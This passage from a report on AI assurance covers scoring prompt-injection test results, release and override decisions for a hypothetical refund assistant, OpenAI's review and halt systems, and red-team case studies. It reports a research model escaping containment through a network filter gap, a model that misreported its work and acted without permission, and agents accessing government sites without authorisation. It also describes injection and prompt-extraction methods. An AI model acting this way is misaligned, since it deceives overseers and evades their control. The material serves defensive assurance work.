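An earlier demonstration of TAIP shows what can happen without a mandatory limit. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, imagined a professional services firm with 2,000 employees that was introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent for answering questions about company policy. The firm's claim was that the two would protect data and resist attack. Seven tests supported it, in two branches:

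| Branch and its weight | Test | Weight in branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, 0.6 | Files have sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| | Rules block summaries of sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| | Logs record Copilot's interactions | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| | Controls block unapproved AI tools | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| User interaction, 0.4 | Automated red teaming | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| | Protection against abusive prompts in use | 0.30 | 0.80 |
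| | Restrictions on who can use the agent | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The data branch scored 0.85 and passed its threshold of 0.80. The interaction branch scored 0.77 and failed, mainly because three of ten prompt injections succeeded. The overall score was 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77, or 81.8%. Since the hypothetical board required 80%, the verdict was "Green with Exceptions".

A fourth successful injection would have reduced the score to 79.8%, below the board's threshold, so the verdict depended on one attempt out of ten. The weights are a more serious problem because red teaming contributes only a fifth of the total. If the other six tests had been perfect, the score would have been exactly 80% even if every injection had succeeded.

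Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can mask local failures, so they keep the failed branch visible as an exception that triggers repairs. That helps a manager who reads the exceptions, but many will look first at the colour. Under the September engine, the firm could make resistance to prompt injection mandatory, and the same results would produce "fail". Someone would still have to choose the mandatory branches before seeing the results.

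### Bayesian updating

A weighted score does not express how likely a claim is to be true. Bayesian updating does, by starting with a judgement about the possible attack success rates and revising it as results arrive. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses the Beta distribution, a curve over all possible rates whose two parameters work like counts:

Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + attacks prevented, β + attacks that succeeded)

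If the retailer initially treats every rate as equally plausible, it starts with Beta(1, 1), and the retest updates this to Beta(592, 10). The probability that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed is then about 8%, which is consistent with the "fail" verdict.

The method depends heavily on which evidence goes into it:

| Evidence included | Probability that the attack success rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
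| The retest only | 8% |
| The retest, plus the 600 clean attempts from before release at a tenth of their weight | 13% |
| The retest, plus the 600 clean attempts at full weight | 76% |
| The retest, plus 900 logged attacks with no recorded success | 93% |

The 76% is calculated correctly, but it treats an assistant with an empty memory and one with three months of notes as the same system. The retailer can reasonably give attempts on the old configuration less weight if it believes the two versions are partly alike. No formula gives the right reduction, and the retailer should choose one before seeing the retest results.

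The 93% has a different cause. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* warns that logs contain only detected attacks. An attacker who obtained a refund with a convincing lie would appear in the logs as an ordinary customer. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) similarly does not count 49 agent runs that raised no flag as evidence of compliance. Red-team results avoid this bias because the testers know how many attacks they made.

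When people disagree about the starting judgement, an analyst can repeat the calculation with several different starting judgements and report the range of results. If the whole range is on one side of the organisation's decision threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

### Structured expert judgement

For some supporting claims, there are no useful counts of past outcomes. Barrett and colleagues discuss the claim that a company would take a dangerous AI system offline within one day of learning that its safety case had failed. A company may never have faced that decision, and one exercise would be weak evidence of what its executives would do when real revenue was at stake.

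The Delphi method collects expert estimates for such questions. Experts answer separately, then see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when its estimates had a standard deviation below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the forecasting site Metaculus.

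The researchers then asked the panel about doubts in a published argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. The panel put the probability that cyber risks would outpace monitoring at 71%, with a standard deviation of only six percentage points over ten repetitions. This small spread shows that the panel is consistent but not that it is right, because all 50 "experts" were the same model and would share most of its mistakes. The method also gave more weight to experts whose estimates changed least between rounds, which rewards experts that ignore good counterarguments.

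For the refund assistant, a few people who know the business would probably be more useful than 50 copies of a model. The retailer could ask a payments manager, a customer service supervisor and an outside security tester to estimate separately how likely staff are to stop all refunds during the Christmas rush. Their reasons may be more useful than the average of their estimates, especially if one of them knows that only two employees have the necessary access.

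The three methods suit different parts of the case. Bayesian updating fits the attack tests, which provide counts from known attempts. Expert judgement fits questions about people and rare events. A weighted score can help the retailer follow general trends from month to month, but it should not be able to override a mandatory limit.

### Dependent evidence and double counting

Combining probabilities requires knowing how the claims relate. Bloomfield and Rushby take three supporting claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, and show how much the overall result varies:

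| Relationship between the claims | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true; nothing known about how they are related | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All must be true; independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| All must be true; each is more likely if the earlier ones hold | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80)/3 | 85% |
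| All address the same doubts and overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| All address the same doubts independently | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

A weighted average is correct when each claim covers a separate part of the risk and each weight matches the size of its part. For example, the retailer could average the success rates on its four attack routes if it knew what share of attacks used each route. Averaging attack results with process checks and monitoring is not justified, because good results from the checks and monitoring do not offset a successful attack.

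Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. When they multiplied the confidence in each component, they needed 99.3% in each to reach 95% in the whole, and few judgements about the future can justify that much confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplication as a general method because it gives very low results for any large case. They keep it for steps that depend on one another in sequence, such as detecting a new kind of attack, revising the safety case and taking the system offline. With Barrett and colleagues' estimates of 48%, 81% and 56% for these steps, all three would succeed only 22% of the time.

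Assuming independence gives the appealingly high 99.7% in the last row, but two pieces of evidence about the refund assistant may look independent and still share a weakness. If the same LLM judge grades the disclosure tests and the monitoring sample, it could miss the same kind of failure in both, such as a polite reply that reveals an address. Having a different judge, or people, grade one of them would provide more new information than enlarging either sample.

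Double counting is a simpler mistake. Suppose the 600 clean attempts from before release appear in the testers' report, a security dashboard and a summary for the board. A program that treated these as three tests would count 1,800 attempts and lower the upper bound from 0.5% to 0.17%. Giving each attempt a permanent ID would prevent this. The testers should also record the idea behind each attempt, because IDs would not show that 20 attempts were rewordings of one idea.

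### False precision

In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 ways of calculating confidence, including weighted averages and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another). They found implausible results for nine, and two of the other three lacked a worked example that could be reproduced.

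One test used a hypothetical system with 21 hazards and very poor evidence for one of them. Calculated confidence in the system's safety was still 76.5%. Treating 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard lowered that confidence to 7.9%, although neither the system nor the quality of its evidence had changed. Another technique gave 86% confidence that a system was safe, even with only 0.1% confidence that its list of hazards was complete.

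Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should check the logic of a case and resolve its defeaters before calculating anything. The poor evidence would then stop the assessment before an average could hide it. This is a good answer if the reviewers find the weakness, but if they miss it, the calculation may make the case look more reliable than it is.

Avoiding numbers altogether has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

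For the refund assistant, the most useful numbers are the direct test results. The retailer could publish its verdict as "fail: 9 of 600 attacks succeeded (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.69% to 2.83%), limit 1%", together with the configuration, the expiry date and the unresolved doubts. The overall score of 0.985 could go in an appendix, rounded to two digits.

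## Using the evidence to decide on use and safeguards

After three months the refund assistant's verdict is "fail", because nine of 600 attacks obtained an improper refund and the evidence no longer supports the claimed limit of 1%. The retailer could withdraw the assistant, repair it, restrict it, or accept the risk for a while. The right choice depends on the cost of the failure and of each safeguard, and on how well the retailer could serve its customers without the assistant.

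### The available choices

| Choice | When it fits | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Current evidence meets every mandatory limit | All customers can use it |
| Staged release | The tests went well, but real use may bring surprises | It handles 1% of conversations in the first month |
| Narrower use | Failures are concentrated in one kind of task | It stops handling claims about lost parcels |
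| Human approval | People reliably catch what the model misses | An employee confirms suspicious refunds |
| Fewer permissions | The application can do more than its job requires | It can look up only the customer's own orders |
| Rollback | A recent change caused the failure, and the old version still exists | The retailer restores last month's instructions |
| Suspension | Serious harm could occur before a repair is ready | Employees take over all conversations |
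| Retirement | No affordable repair exists, or nobody needs the application | The retailer revokes its access to payments and deletes its notes |

A "pass" supports release, and a "pass with exceptions" usually supports release with a restriction that addresses the exception. After an "inconclusive" verdict, the safest course is often to return to the last configuration with valid evidence. A "fail" rules out unrestricted use, but most of the options in the table remain available.

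Staged release limits losses, but it produces little evidence about attacks. If the assistant handled 1% of conversations, it would receive about three attacks in a month, too few to estimate how often attacks succeed. It would also have about 3,000 ordinary conversations, enough to reveal common mistakes.

Rollback has a similar limitation. If the assistant's growing memory caused the nine refunds, restoring an older model would leave that memory in place, so the retailer would also have to restore an older copy of the memory.

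### Where pass marks come from

For losses of money, a simple calculation gives a starting point for the pass mark:

highest acceptable success rate = acceptable yearly loss / (attacks a year × loss per successful attack)

The assistant faces 3,650 attacks a year, and each successful one costs the retailer at most $200. If the retailer can accept a loss of $7,300 a year, the assistant passes if no more than 7,300 / (3,650 × 200), or 1%, of attacks succeed.

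A bank whose assistant could transfer $50,000 would need to hold the attack success rate to one in 25,000 to keep its losses equally low. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 75,000 attempts without a success, so the bank would do better to lower the transfer limit. The acceptable rate also falls as attacks become more frequent. If scripts brought the retailer ten times as many attacks, its acceptable rate would fall to 0.1%.

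By contrast, the retailer can accept a higher attack success rate when it can reverse some of the harm. If it can usually reclaim 40% of an improper refund, each successful attack costs $120, and the same yearly loss allows a success rate of almost 1.7%. Nobody can take back a disclosed address, so the retailer's second pass mark allows no disclosures.

The decision also depends on how the alternative to AI would perform. Suppose the retailer's employees pay 2% of the same false claims. Replacing the assistant with employees would then raise the yearly loss from $10,950 to $14,600, even though the assistant failed its test. The comparison is fair only if both face the same attacks, but a script can send far more claims to an assistant than to a person on the telephone.

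### Fixed limits and expected losses

At a success rate of 0.5%, the expected direct loss is 3,650 × 0.005 × $200, or $3,650 a year. At 1.5% it is $10,950. Only the lower rate meets the retailer's limit, though the difference in loss is just $20 a day. Closer to the limit, rates of 0.99% and 1.01% lead to opposite decisions even though their expected losses differ by only $146 a year.

Expected-loss reasoning adds up the probable losses from each choice and selects the choice with the lowest total. Unlike a fixed limit, it can take account of benefits. But somebody has to estimate the losses, and a manager who wants to release a product can usually find estimates that favour release. A limit set in advance is harder to argue away just before launch.

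Very different risks can also have the same average cost. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $36.5 million has an expected cost of $3,650, about the same as 18 improper refunds. The refunds are a routine expense, but the larger loss could bankrupt the company.

Fixed limits suit severe or irreversible harms, while small, frequent harms can be assessed by their expected losses. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in 2023 for developers of the most capable models, describes a process for setting fixed limits. Developers specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if those safeguards are not in place.

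### Comparing three safeguards

The retailer is considering clearing the memory, lowering the refund limit to $50, or having an employee approve every refund. The table uses invented costs and assumes that the assistant pays 1,000 refunds a day, 300 of them above $50, and that each employee check takes two minutes and costs $1. Without its notes, the assistant would pass 40 more cases a day to employees. The table also assumes that the memory caused the rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, and that employees catch 35% of false claims, the rate in the earlier example of planted damage reports.

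| Choice | Attacks that succeed | Most an attack can gain | Extra checks a day | Fraud a year | Staff cost a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5% | $200 | 0 | $10,950 | $0 | $10,950 |
| Clear the memory | 0.5% | $200 | 40 | $3,650 | $14,600 | $18,250 |
| Lower the limit to $50 | 1.5% | $50 | 300 | $2,738 | $109,500 | $112,238 |
| Approve every refund | 0.98% | $200 | 1,000 | $7,118 | $365,000 | $372,118 |

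Clearing the memory makes a successful attack less likely, and only 40 customers a day notice the difference. The lower limit reduces the harm from each successful attack, but it makes 300 customers a day wait for an employee, and attackers could cancel the saving by making four times as many attempts. Requiring employees to approve every refund is the worst choice here because it delays 1,000 customers a day and employees still miss most of the fraud.

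If the retailer considers only direct losses, it should change nothing. This result is fairly sensitive to the attack success rate. Clearing the memory would be cheaper if the true rate were above 2.5%, and the retest's confidence interval (0.69% to 2.83%) includes rates that high.

Approval works better when it is selective. Suppose automatic triggers send ten suspicious refunds a day to an employee, including four in five of the fraudulent ones. If the employee caught 35% of the fraudulent refunds sent for review, the reviews would cost slightly more than they saved. If a clearer approval screen raised that catch rate to 80%, the total cost would fall to about $7,600 a year, less than any choice in the table, and the attack success rate would fall to 0.54%. The retailer should therefore measure how well its employees catch false claims before relying on them.

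### How a possible data leak changes the choice

The table leaves out the risk of leaking customer data. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leak would cost the retailer $500,000 in investigations, customer notices and lost business, and that the chance of a leak in any year is 3% with the present memory and 1% without it. The assumed chance is higher with the memory because an assistant that has learned to please customers may also disclose more.

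The expected cost of a leak is then $15,000 a year with the memory and $5,000 without it. Adding these to the earlier totals gives $25,950 for no change and $23,250 for clearing the memory, so clearing it is now the cheaper option. This holds whenever clearing the memory lowers the yearly chance of a leak by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

Testing cannot settle whether the reduction is that large. If all 3,650 yearly attacks sought customer data, a 3% yearly chance of a leak would mean about one attempt in 120,000 succeeded. The testers would need about 360,000 attempts without a leak to support such a low rate. Expected-loss calculations that include a rare disaster often depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

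The retailer could reduce the risk of a leak with a permission that makes the order lookup return only the signed-in customer's orders, whatever the model requests. The refund limit and human approval of payments would not help, because the assistant would disclose an address in its reply. If the permission cut the yearly chance of a leak to 0.1% with or without the notes, keeping the memory would again be cheaper.

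A sensible decision would be to restrict the lookup immediately, delete customers' ratings from the notes, and send the ten most suspicious refunds each day to an employee. The ratings are the suspected cause of the problem, and deleting them should degrade the service less than clearing the whole memory. The testers should then repeat all 600 attempts and the legitimate claims.

In the meantime, the assistant could stay in use. Two weeks of attacks at 1.5% would cost about $420, while suspending the assistant for two weeks would cost $280,000, or $20,000 a day, if each conversation costs $2 more with an employee. That comparison would change if testers had found an attack that disclosed addresses. Full suspension is worth its cost once the chance of a $500,000 leak exceeds 4% a day.

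### Who accepts the residual risk

If the assistant stays in use after a "fail", somebody has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls have been applied. The developers should not make this decision, because they would be judging their own work. For the refund assistant, the head of payments is a better choice, since fraud losses come out of that person's budget. The finance director could decide on losses above a set amount. The US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E follows the same principle. It ranks hazards by severity and probability, and has more senior officials accept the greater risks.

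A company can accept a loss of its own money more easily than a risk to other people. Customers would bear much of the harm from a leak, and they have not agreed to take that risk. Any decision that affects customer data should therefore need approval from the retailer's head of data protection, who should be free to refuse.

At OpenAI, different groups advise on deployment, make the decision and oversee the process. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's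 restructuring, quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally requested that models be delayed.

Stopping an application should need less authority than restarting it. Mistakenly stopping a retailer's refunds for an hour causes some inconvenience, but mistakenly restarting them during an attack could cost the retailer thousands of dollars. The retailer could let anyone on duty stop refunds and require the head of payments to approve a restart.

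### What to record when someone overrides a verdict

An override is a decision to use an application despite a "fail" or "inconclusive" verdict. It needs a fuller record than the Cloud Security Alliance recommends for a policy exception:

- The original verdict, such as "fail: 9 of 600 attacks, limit 1%", and the configuration to which it applies.
- The reason for continuing, with the estimated losses from continuing and from stopping.
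- The name of the person who accepts the risk, and the reasons of anyone who objected.
- Any temporary safeguards, and evidence that they work.
- The date on which the override ends, and the events that would end it sooner, such as one disclosed address or five improper refunds.

The retailer should leave the verdict recorded as "fail". If it changed the verdict to "pass", next quarter's reviewers would compare their results with a false pass. Kapusta and colleagues call a system assured only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in its main claim and have accepted the assurance case. An assistant used under an override is therefore not assured in their sense, although using it may still be reasonable.

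To override an "inconclusive" verdict, the retailer also needs to state what evidence is missing, when it should arrive, and the worst result it considers plausible. Suppose the supplier changed the model yesterday and a retest takes two days. Even at 6%, the rate in the first round of pre-release tests, two days of attacks would cost about $240. The retailer has no such ceiling for customer data, so it should confirm that the restricted lookup still works before letting the new model use it.

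Some overrides become permanent because people keep renewing them. If the head of payments extends the exception every two weeks for a year, the real limit is no longer 1%. The retailer should allow perhaps one renewal, then either fix the assistant or openly adopt a new limit and explain why.

### Conditions for use in health care, finance and defence

Health care regulators weigh a product's risks against its benefits to patients. Under the US medical device regulation 21 CFR 860.7, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that, for its intended uses and conditions of use, its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable in a tool for a fatal disease that doctors would otherwise miss, but unacceptable in one for routine check-ups. Many devices instead reach the market by being as safe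 and effective as a similar device already on sale.

These rules cover only products that count as medical devices, so a product's declared scope matters a great deal. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, considers an assistant that answers questions about how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could breach regulatory boundaries, so Zhou makes refusing or redirecting such questions an explicit target for testing. Testing only for accuracy would not detect a failure to refuse or redirect.

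In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, focuses more on keeping services running. It makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. Most firms must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year and have a plan for leaving the suppliers that support those functions. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. However, a bank that uses an outside model to handle payments needs a way to continue without the supplier, so it has to consider rollback and suspension before release.

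The non-binding US defence framework proposed by Kapusta and colleagues in 2025 defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. A system can go into use only after its stakeholders accept the top-level assurance case. They must consider the known residual risks and the risk that people have misunderstood the system. Once in use, the system must be reassessed at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. The framework sets no pass marks and assigns no roles, so each programme has to decide how much risk is too much and who may accept it.

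A retailer could borrow from each sector by comparing the assistant with the service employees would provide, testing a way to work without the supplier, and requiring a formal acceptance that lapses when the assistant's use changes. It would gain little from doing as much paperwork as an air force when the assistant is handling a $200 refund.

### OpenAI's release reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before its own staff may use the model in their daily work, and again before public release.

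日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document, reports that the safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own. When staff use a model, it has access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. Before public release, it adds further safety tests, arranges outside testing for the most capable models, and re-examines alerts from the period of staff use.

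On 28 September 2026, while this system was taking shape, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model could complete more difficult tasks without help than its predecessors. But it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

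This decision resembles using a comparative pass mark, with the previous model as the standard. A weighted average might have hidden both declines behind the gain in capability. For the refund assistant, the equivalent would be a new model that solved more customers' problems but sometimes reported refunds it had not made.

### How quickly a halt takes effect

A decision to stop an application protects people only once the application stops. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline used a gap in the network's filters to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone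 stopped it by hand. Almost 90% of the time between the event and the halt came after a person knew about the problem.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It cuts off the computing service that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. Most of the delay occurs because the service briefly stores its permissions to run, according to 日本時事新聞, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to notice a problem and agree to stop the model.

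The retailer needs a simpler version, a switch in the payment service that blocks refunds regardless of what the model requests. In the earlier example of an attack that produced 20 improper $200 refunds an hour, a halt after 35 seconds would limit the further loss to about $39, compared with $10,000 after two and a half hours. If the switch fails, payments should stop by default, but the assistant can safely keep answering questions about opening hours.

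### Pressure to release and the cost of stopping

Managers can come to see safety reviews as an obstacle even when they are worthwhile, because the cost of a delay is visible and the attack it prevents may never appear in any accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its reviews since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation can run the same tests faster, but it does not give people more time to think about an unexpected result.

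The cancelled release is evidence that a developer can resist this pressure even with a launch date set. But the circumstances were unusual, and a company under less scrutiny might decide differently. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that its pause in training hurt its competitive position and that a developer which holds back alone can fall behind. It proposes common rules so that its rivals would have to wait too. OpenAI would benefit from restraining its competitors, but the problem is real. Retailers face a smaller version of it when a competitor already offers instant refunds. Within one company, it helps to set the limits before anyone announces a launch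 date, and to make sure the bonus of the person who accepts the risk doesn't depend on the launch.

Too much caution can also be expensive. Under the retailer's change plan, a new model version with an acceptable true rate of 0.5% would fail its test about four times in five. If every failure led to two weeks of suspension, the retailer would usually spend $280,000 to avoid about $140 of fraud. After seeing this happen a few times, employees would probably look for ways around the test. A failed test should therefore lead to the least costly restriction that controls the harm, with full suspension only when a narrower restriction cannot control it.

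OpenAI's pauses were limited in this way. The September pause stopped training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models, but ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). After the August pause, OpenAI restored a more restricted way for models to run code, then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

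The retailer could bring its assistant back in a similar order after a suspension. It could first let the assistant answer general questions, then look up orders, then pay refunds of up to $50. It would restore the $200 limit only after the assistant had passed the full set of 600 attempts.

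## Results from pilots and case studies

Several organisations have tried parts of this approach on real applications, but most tested an application once or twice, and few followed its behaviour over time. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of the costs and problems of testing than of whether combining it with ongoing validation prevents harm.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched its pilot in February 2025 and had paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms by May. About half of the participants were based in Singapore, and the others came from eight places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The applications covered ten industries, such as banking, health care and technology. Twelve were for employees rather than the public, and twelve kept a person in the loop. Only three used an LLM to direct an agent's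 steps, so the pilot provides little evidence about applications that act through tools, like the refund assistant.

Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group of users. Most of the testing therefore took place after release, but as a single exercise rather than ongoing monitoring. The rules also limited the pilot to technical testing and excluded compliance with processes.

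The organisations cared most about accuracy, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content. Testers used adversarial red teaming in seven cases and standard benchmarks in five. Fourteen used LLM judges, usually with people checking the verdicts. Most ran only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test took up much of the time.

Some participants may have underestimated how many cases they needed. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only

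1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main point that testers cannot find rare failures by brute force alone.

Changi General Hospital has an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for patients. The testing firm SoftServe compared its final output with a medical expert's answer, then added two tests of the intermediate steps. One checked whether the model had extracted the key facts correctly. The other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what recommendation should follow. These tests help to show whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline. Ordinary code can run both. According to the pilot's report, a summary score may weight all facts equally, even though a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy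 report could make the whole summary worthless.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two firms tested AskMax, a chatbot that answers questions from passengers at Changi Airport. PRISM Eval made thousands of adversarial attempts in six areas of content safety, while Guardrails AI simulated many kinds of ordinary user and also looked for needless refusals. Because the firms looked for different failures, their work cannot show whether two testers would reach the same verdict on one application. *What's next?*, the closing chapter of the foundation's report on the pilot, says participants wanted standards that would ensure such agreement.

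Other cases revealed practical problems. In AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), guardrails that worked in English could fail in Chinese. The testers also had not anticipated how their heavy traffic would affect the application interface's defences against floods of requests. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), testers of a customer service chatbot found it hard to interpret an attack success rate without a similar application to compare it with.

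IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot cannot show how many applications failed, how many release decisions changed, or whether incidents became less common afterwards.

### The sandbox that followed

AI Verify Foundation continued the work as a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026, so the total of 30 appears to include the pilot.

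Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, participants agree to publish limited details in a set format, but their test results stay confidential. The case studies are best read as accounts by the organisations and their paid or prospective suppliers, even though a public body publishes them.

AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* is the clearest example of a test that led to a change and then a retest. A medical school at Nanyang Technological University uses the voicebot to play patients for its students. Testers from Knovel Engineering asked it 29 clinical questions in each of three sessions, using a warm, a neutral and a curt voice, and repeated the exercise in English and Chinese. They also tried to make it reveal its instructions, for example by claiming to be quality inspectors.

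The school then made repairs and Knovel tested again. The voicebot resisted prompt injection better, but the updates had made its handling of the two languages unstable. A retest limited to prompt injection would have missed this new problem. This supports rerunning the full set of tests after a repair, though the participants published no rates and did not follow how students later used the voicebot.

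**An assistant for bank employees.** AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* covers an application that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits at the technology arm of Thailand's KASIKORNBANK. The security firm Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques and four forms of language to make 1,276 test cases. The assistant named specific shares to buy, although it was not supposed to give investment advice. It also began to describe how it retrieved information, which could help an attacker.

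Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. Each language had 319 cases, so if about 10% of attacks succeeded, a gap of less than roughly 4.7 percentage points could be chance. Attacks in Thai written with Roman letters succeeded less often, but only because the assistant failed to understand them. Testers can check for this by also making ordinary requests in the same language. If the assistant fails at those too, its low attack success rate is not evidence of security.

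The participants recommend stronger controls and closer monitoring of risky outputs. They do not report which changes the bank made or how the assistant behaved afterwards.

AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes how the firm AIDX tested a JobStreet feature that tells candidates how well they fit an advertised job. AIDX hid adversarial instructions in the profiles of invented candidates, and JobStreet's owner, SEEK, paired the profiles with real advertisements in a separate test environment. To look for bias, AIDX compared the results for profiles that differed only in attributes such as gender or race. The participants observed that strict guardrails made the answers less useful, but did not report any resulting decision about release.

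They also warn that a crash or a timeout can act as an "accidental safety gate" by stopping an application from answering a harmful request. The retailer could easily mistake such errors for successful defenses in its own tests. If 60 of its 600 clean attempts ended because the payment service timed out, only 540 would count, and the upper bound on the attack success rate would rise from 0.50% to 0.55%. Testers should record these errors separately and repeat the attempts.

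**Analysis of misinformation.** AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* describes a platform that predicts how people may react to news and other media. AIDX inserted adversarial instructions into news transcripts and ran the same tests with two competing sets of guardrails. The tests measured the share of cases where the output showed none of the risks defined by ST Engineering, the platform's owner. Needless refusals and empty outputs do not lower this share, so ST Engineering has to count them separately.

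AIDX tested the platform from the outside and could not always tell whether the model, the surrounding code or a guardrail had caused an empty answer. ST Engineering spent about four days reviewing the results and the platform's readiness for deployment. The published account gives no scores and does not name the guardrails chosen.

### An outside assessment of two systems

The sandbox covers the technical half of combined assurance. The framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also covers how an organisation builds and runs a system. It has four parts: a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities, a rubric for rating the process and its results, and a template for the final report. Assessors can use the framework at several points in a system's life, including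 after release.

The researchers applied the framework to a tool that labels business documents in a large private firm and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They concluded that the framework was usable in both organisations and could find problems specific to each system, but that assessors need flexibility and the timing of an assessment matters.

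The two cases are evidence that an outsider can examine process and results together, but weaker evidence that doing so makes systems safer. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as the extent to which an approach can be shown to cause its desired effects, and two cases without a comparison group cannot show that. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between good processes and good outcomes, and call for larger and longer studies. They also tested a framework they had designed, so a trial by assessors with no stake in it would be more convincing.

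### UK guidance and two portfolio cases

The UK government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, gives public bodies a common starting point for their own plans. It matches 21 quality attributes, such as security and fairness, to seven phases from planning to monitoring. Teams should test in proportion to the risk and retest when the data, the model or the surrounding software changes. Senior officials are responsible for deciding whether to proceed.

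*How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), an announcement from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), says that the framework went through a cross-government workshop and reviews by a working group. These reviews can catch unclear or impractical advice, but only a trial could show whether departments that follow the framework have fewer failures.

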